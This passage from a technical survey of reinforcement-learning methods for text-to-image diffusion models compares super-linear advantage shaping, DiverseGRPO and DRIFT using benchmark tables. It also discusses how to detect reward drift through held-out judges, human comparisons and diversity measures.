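Comparing every pair becomes slow as groups grow. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method tolerates some errors by the judge. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92.

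### Giving large differences more weight

Sun and colleagues keep the scores but change how they become updates. Their method, super-linear advantage shaping, assumes that a large difference in reward is more likely to be real than a small one. It subtracts the group's mean to get Δr and then raises the difference to a power:

A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1 + γ)

With γ set to 1 for illustration, image D in the first group of CLIP scores has a Δr of 0.015 and an advantage of 0.000225. In the nearly equal group, it has a Δr of 0.0015 and an advantage of 0.00000225, a hundred times smaller. Ordinary GRPO would make the two advantages equal, and mean subtraction alone would make them differ by a factor of ten. To keep the updates at a workable size, the method then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Ban and colleagues do.

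The calculation requires no extra images or judges, but it amplifies confident errors, such as when a detector fails to recognize a correctly drawn table and that picture scores far below the others.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with DanceGRPO, using HPS-v2.1 and CLIP together as the reward. UniGenBench++ is an extended version of UniGenBench with short and long prompts.

| Training of FLUX.1 Dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
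|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| Super-linear advantage shaping | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

The new method prevented most of the damage that DanceGRPO caused, but it barely improved on the untrained model. On GenEval, the counting score still fell from 0.74 to 0.64. On short prompts, the score for legible text fell from 37.6 to 28.2 with either method. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores on long prompts to training data made up mostly of short ones. The comparison changes both the power and the normalization, so it does not show how much the power contributes.

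### Keeping the images varied

Even an accurate reward can make a model's pictures too similar. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a model's images for a prompt into kinds, such as portraits from the front and portraits in profile. If w_k is the share of kind k and r_k is its average reward, they describe training as

change in w_k = w_k × (r_k − average reward of all images)

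If front views average 0.90 and profiles 0.89, front views gradually take over, although the profiles are nearly as good.

DiverseGRPO counteracts this with a bonus for rare kinds of image. It clusters the images for a prompt using DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity as people do. Each image then gets a bonus proportional to √(N / n_k), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n_k is the number in that image's cluster. With 20 front views and four profiles, each front view gets 1.10 and each profile 2.45, before weighting. An image can also be rare because it is bad, and DiverseGRPO, unlike GARDO, adds the bonus to below-average images too.

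The second part of DiverseGRPO protects the early denoising steps. The researchers found that about 66% of the variety depends on the first third of the steps. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those early steps because its formula divides by the amount of fresh noise, which is largest at the start. DiverseGRPO leaves out that division for the first four steps and applies no penalty afterwards.

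When the researchers trained with PickScore or HPSv3, average DreamSim distances were 14 to 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO, and quality scores were also slightly higher. But they ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, the usual safeguard, because the penalty slowed improvement. The comparison therefore shows an advantage only over training without that safeguard.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which combines three changes:

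- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that look most alike. The aim is to exclude outliers whose rewards would pull the model too strongly in one direction.
- It adds a little noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, mostly in the early denoising steps.
- It gives each image a capped bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the rest of its group.

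When the researchers tested the first change separately, training on eight images selected from 16 gave higher diversity and a higher reward than training on all 16, even though the change seems to work against diversity. Generating the extra images and selecting from them made training 28% slower than generating only eight. The researchers' claim that the bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged is doubtful, because in their formula the bonus depends on the finished image and so can change which image scores highest.

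The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several methods, using PickScore as the reward. Recall here is roughly the share of the original model's range of images that the trained model can still produce.

| Training | Normalized PickScore | DreamSim diversity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
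| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

DRIFT did best in this comparison, but it still lost more than a quarter of the original DreamSim diversity and most of the recall. The KL baseline used a β of only 0.001, so the table gives little evidence of what a stronger penalty could preserve.

### Detecting drift

The most common check is a held-out judge, one not used in training. It helps only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. In the GARDO experiments, HPSv3 revealed the damage from training on an object detector. But when Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, the held-out scores from ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic measure all rose even though the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, so one preference model can be a poor check on another. A judge aimed at specific faults,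 such as ArtifactReward, may work better, as long as it is not also a training reward. A judge also stops being independent once developers use it to choose which checkpoint to keep.

Human comparisons provide a check that does not share the reward models' errors. A developer can fix a set of prompts and starting noise, generate images at regular intervals during training, and have people compare them with the original model's images. A small number of comparisons can reveal only large changes. With 300 independent comparisons, an observed win rate of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. A fixed collection of pairs that people have already judged, like Hong and colleagues' 202, costs less to reuse, but it tests the reward model rather than the image generator and may become less relevant as the generator's images change.

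The gains reported here for GARDO, Pref-GRPO, super-linear advantage shaping, DiverseGRPO and DRIFT all come from automatic scores, supported by sample images the researchers selected. The only human check among these results was of Gemini, the UniGenBench judge. Five annotators reviewed 400 of its decisions, and it agreed with the majority 83% of the time. This supports using the benchmark but does not show that people prefer Pref-GRPO's images.

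Diversity measures can reveal a loss of variety in a model's outputs that cannot be detected by scoring images one at a time. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes DivGenBench, a benchmark built for this purpose, and DisCo, a training method that penalizes similar faces within one picture. But incorrect or noisy images can also raise a diversity score, so a higher score is not always better. The measure used for evaluation should also not be one used in training. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO both train with DreamSim and report it as a result, and GARDO does the same with the image network DINOv3. For DRIFT, recall is therefore better evidence than the DreamSim score.
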